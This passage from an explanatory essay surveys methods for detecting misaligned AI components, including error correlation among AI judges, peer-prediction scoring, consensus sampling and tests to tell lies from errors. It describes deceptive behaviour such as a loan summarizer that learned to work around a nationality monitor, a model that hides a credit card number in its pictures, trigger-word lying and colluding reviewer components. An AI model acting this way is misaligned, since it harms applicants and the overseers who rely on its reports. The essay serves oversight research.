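With independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. The panel is therefore as reliable as this many independent judges:

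*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Five models with ρ = 0.25 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5 independent models. Twenty such models count as about 3.5, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/ρ = 4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between AI judges' errors using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

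All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike.

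Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentences too. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent judges. Keeping only the best model from each family didn't help, since those seven counted as 1.9. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a clearer benefit from mixing families, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges still counted as only about 2.6, although the panel did better than any single judge.

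An observer should therefore take more notice of disagreement than of agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example from a system for comparing models on the same application. The system had accepted a faulty translation without any sign of trouble, and the fault was found only because a second model, which the developers were trying out to save money, gave a different result. The paper calls disagreement "strong evidence that something deserves a look". This is consistent with an alarm that means only a 6% chance of misalignment, because most things worth looking at will be ordinary errors.

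Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how well disagreement reveals such errors. They gave the first model's answer to a second model and measured the probability it assigned to each word. In their example, the first model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second assigns "1942" a low probability. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model rated a wrong answer as less probable than a right one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the first model's own uncertainty gave 59%. The method worked even when the second model wasn't the stronger one. But it detects answers that look wrong to another model, and a misaligned component may give true answers most of the time and mislead only on the few questions relevant to its goals.

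### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

*Peer prediction* uses comparison to reward honesty as well as to detect dishonesty. Economists designed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

Suppose models A and B answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely B was to give the answer it gave, first without seeing A's answer and then after seeing it. A's score is

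log(probability after seeing A's answer) − log(probability before).

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, A scores log 3, or about 1.1. If A's answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, A scores log ½, or about −0.7. The models take turns in each role, and the scores are averages over many comparisons.

A model can score well without copying the others. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, so a well-informed answer can help predict a mistaken one. A misleading answer usually makes the other answers harder to predict.

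Qiu and colleagues' first guarantee assumes that all the models share a prior. In that case, no model can improve its expected score by being dishonest if the others answer honestly, and no other stable set of strategies gives any model a higher expected score than it gets when all are honest. Since real models don't share a prior, they also proved an approximate version for models whose priors differ by a limited amount. This version requires a large enough group of answering models and experts, all drawn from the same population. Both guarantees concern the case where one model changes its strategy alone.

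In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model of that size, or even one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well.

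Another experiment tested whether the scores reveal which model is deceptive. It used two copies of one model, one instructed to be honest and the other to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models. If it had a 75% chance of scoring higher on each question, it would do so on most of 25 independent questions more than 99% of the time, so an observer can learn a lot from many questions even though a single question reveals little.

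A weak expert often worked better than a strong one. A strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, but a weak one depends on A's answer, so a misleading answer does more damage. This could help supervise models that are more capable than any trusted judge.

The method can fail when too many models deceive. In one test with four models, the honest ones scored higher when one model was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when two or three were. The method worked better with a much smaller expert. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics but −0.56 for general knowledge, where worse answers tended to score higher.

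Most of the deceptive models had been instructed to deceive, but the method also worked on one that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training with human feedback. A component that deceives only on rare questions would be harder to find because its average score could still be excellent. An observer should therefore calculate a separate score for questions where a hidden goal might matter.

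### Limiting harm without finding the culprit

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know which component is misaligned, as long as it can't do much damage. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine models so that the result is nearly as safe as the safest of them. The method is meant for harms that nobody can reliably find by inspecting an output, such as a deliberate security hole in a long program.

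Although a person can't say how likely she was to write a particular program, a language model can calculate the probability it would have given to any text. *Consensus sampling* uses these probabilities. The user chooses a number *s* of models that she hopes are safe, without having to know which they are, and a maximum number of attempts *R*. Each attempt goes like this:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce an output.
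2. Calculate the probability that each model would have produced that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them.

If no attempt succeeds, the system gives no answer. Suppose there are two models and *s* is 1. If one model has a 1% chance of producing the output and the other has a 0.01% chance, the system accepts it with a probability of 0.01/0.505, or about 2%. If both have the same chance of producing it, the system always accepts it.

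Kalai and colleagues proved that when models are combined, the chance of a harmful output is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. With two models, *s* = 1 and *R* = 10, if the safer model has a one-in-a-million chance of inserting a security hole, the combined system's chance is at most one in 100,000, even if the other model would insert one every time. No one has to define "harmful" in advance, because the guarantee holds for every set of outputs.

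The guarantee is only useful when harm from the safest model is very rare. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gave the example of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, which might work 5% of the time with today's models. With *R* at 10, the limit would be 50%. Such tricks also often exploit faults that many models share. But a fault that someone planted would have to be in several models to get through.

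The other drawback is that the system may refuse to answer. Kalai and colleagues' limit on how often this happens holds only if most of the models are safe and their likely outputs overlap. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 between those two, the chance of no answer after *R* attempts is at most 0.9^*R*. This limit is 35% for ten attempts and takes 44 attempts to fall below 1%. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals but weakens the safety guarantee.

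A small experiment tested consensus sampling on two ordinary image generators and one that hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a generator at random would have produced such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none over 30 prompts. With one attempt per prompt, it gave no picture for 37% of the prompts, but with four attempts it gave a picture for every prompt. With so few prompts, the true rate of harmful pictures could still be as high as 12%.

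The method is harder to apply to long texts, because two sound models rarely give much probability to the same thousand words. A refusal may just mean that they phrase things differently. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short answers such as chemical formulas. It also doesn't identify which component is at fault. A later proposal, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), records failed attempts and uses them to exclude models that seem unsafe for a given task.

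### A procedure for AI components

Suppose one AI component writes software updates and another reviews them. An observer suspects that the writer aims to get its updates approved whether or not they are safe. She could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the question.** She asks both components the same thing in the same words, such as "Will this update let an outsider read customer records?" She also decides beforehand how large a gap will count as an alarm.
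2. **Record what each component has seen.** This includes its instructions, files and tools, as well as the evidence it gives. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a standard format for such records, and a rule that a system may not carry out a plan or store a memory without one. They illustrate the format but leave a test of it in a working system to future work.
3. **Exchange calibrated probabilities.** She collects separate estimates first, and corrects each component's numbers using its past record. The components then share their estimates and findings, and she asks again. She keeps the first estimates in case one component simply gives way.
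4. **Compare the remaining gap with a baseline.** Suppose that on similar questions in which the writer has no stake, the two end up more than 20 percentage points apart 10% of the time. On 50 questions about its own updates, she should then expect about five such gaps. If she finds 12 or more, chance alone would explain it only about three times in a thousand, provided the questions are independent.
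5. **Change the stakes.** For each update, she decides at random whether the writer's estimate will affect approval, tells it so, and leaves the files unchanged. As with Clara's maintenance reports, a gap that appears only when the estimate matters points to a goal rather than a misreading of the evidence.
6. **Check a sample against the truth.** She has people test some of the updates, including ones the components agreed about. If 8% of the agreed answers were false, a random sample of 50 would miss them all less than 2% of the time.

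Only the last step can find faults that both components share, so she shouldn't drop it when alarms are rare. The sample has to be random, because if she checks only the alarms, she will never learn how often there is a fault when no alarm is raised.

The fifth step is the least certain. A component that recognises the change as a test may behave well throughout, and one that has been told its estimate doesn't matter may not believe it. The step can therefore support a suspicion about a component but can't rule one out.

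Nobody appears to have tested all six steps together. Researchers have tested parts of the sequence, such as correcting probabilities before exchanging them and using disagreement to find errors, but mostly on questions with known answers and models without hidden goals. A proper test would place components with known hidden goals among sound ones, run the full sequence, and count how many of each set off the alarm. This would replace the illustrative 60% and 10% with measured figures, at least for the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to create.

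### Telling a lie from an error

Suppose the writer says that an update is safe, and tests show that it isn't. The observer now knows that the answer was false, but not whether the writer lied or made a mistake. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), explains why this is difficult to settle even for researchers who can run a model as often as they like.

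One reason is that a model may mislead by habit. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe, with a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it let into the garden. Its owner wrongly thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have no view about what its owner thinks.

They describe a similar case with two AI components. One summarized loan applications, and the other read the summaries and decided whether to approve the loans. Training rewarded the summarizer for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The summarizer learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. The harm to the applicants is the same either way,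 but a model that plans could find new ways round a new monitor.

Researchers often produce examples of lying by putting a model in a story where its character should lie, but it is unclear whether a model that plays along is trying to deceive anybody. The prompt may also change what the model treats as true. If a component reads a document that wrongly says an update has passed its security tests, it may call the update safe in that conversation and unsafe in another without the document, and it would not be lying in either.

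Smith and colleagues suggest running the model in closely related situations to see what its answer depends on. An observer could remove the document, or tell the writer that the reviewer has already found the security hole. If the writer then admits the hole exists, it probably had the information all along. If it still calls the update safe, it may not have understood the code. Running many such variations is more informative than asking the writer whether it lied.

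A model's internal activity might help show whether it has learned the right answer when it gives a wrong one. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) compared two versions of the small model GPT-2 that gave the same wrong answers. The first had learned the right answers and gave wrong ones only after a trigger word, while the second had learned only the wrong ones. Nyoma measured how much of each model's internal activity lies outside its eight main patterns. This share was more than twice as high in the first version when it gave a wrong answer. The proposed explanation is that a model that has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one has both answers active at once.

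In three larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, the same measure was higher for lies than for honest answers on every fact tested. But in the comparison with GPT-2, only the lying version had a trigger word in its prompt, which may have caused part of the difference. In the smallest of the three larger models, uncertain answers also raised the measure. Most of the lies were role-play, or moves in a game in which the model had been told to mislead, so Smith and colleagues' objection applies. The measure is promising, but an observer could not yet rely on it to accuse a component of lying.

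She can often act before she knows whether the writer is lying or mistaken. If it repeatedly calls unsafe updates safe, she should stop relying on its estimates either way. The difference matters more for what she does next. More information about security may correct a mistake, but it could help a deceptive writer hide security holes. If the writer had been deceiving her, she would also have to recheck its earlier work on other subjects.

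### Who reads the result

In the illustrative example, the test produces 1,050 alarms, too many for most people to investigate by hand. A company may therefore have another component sort them. If that component dismisses half the true alarms, the whole system detects 30 of the 100 misaligned components instead of 60.

The reader is also likely to favour components that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Kim and colleagues found that judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong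 answers they would have given themselves. They underrated more accurate models because they took correct answers for mistakes.

A reader like this that shares a component's fault could dismiss an alarm about that component, or side with it against a better one. Components that can coordinate could also pretend to agree, and the reader might be one of those components. Peer prediction reduces the problem by asking the expert only for probabilities, not a verdict, but those probabilities still have to be honest.

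The observer can leave the reader less to decide by having an ordinary program, rather than a language model, calculate the gaps, compare them with the baseline and raise the alarm. The reader can then rank the alarms by urgency, but it shouldn't be able to delete any. The observer should also mix in cases whose answers she already knows, to measure how many true alarms the reader ranks too low. People should choose and check the random sample themselves, with tools that none of the components can change.
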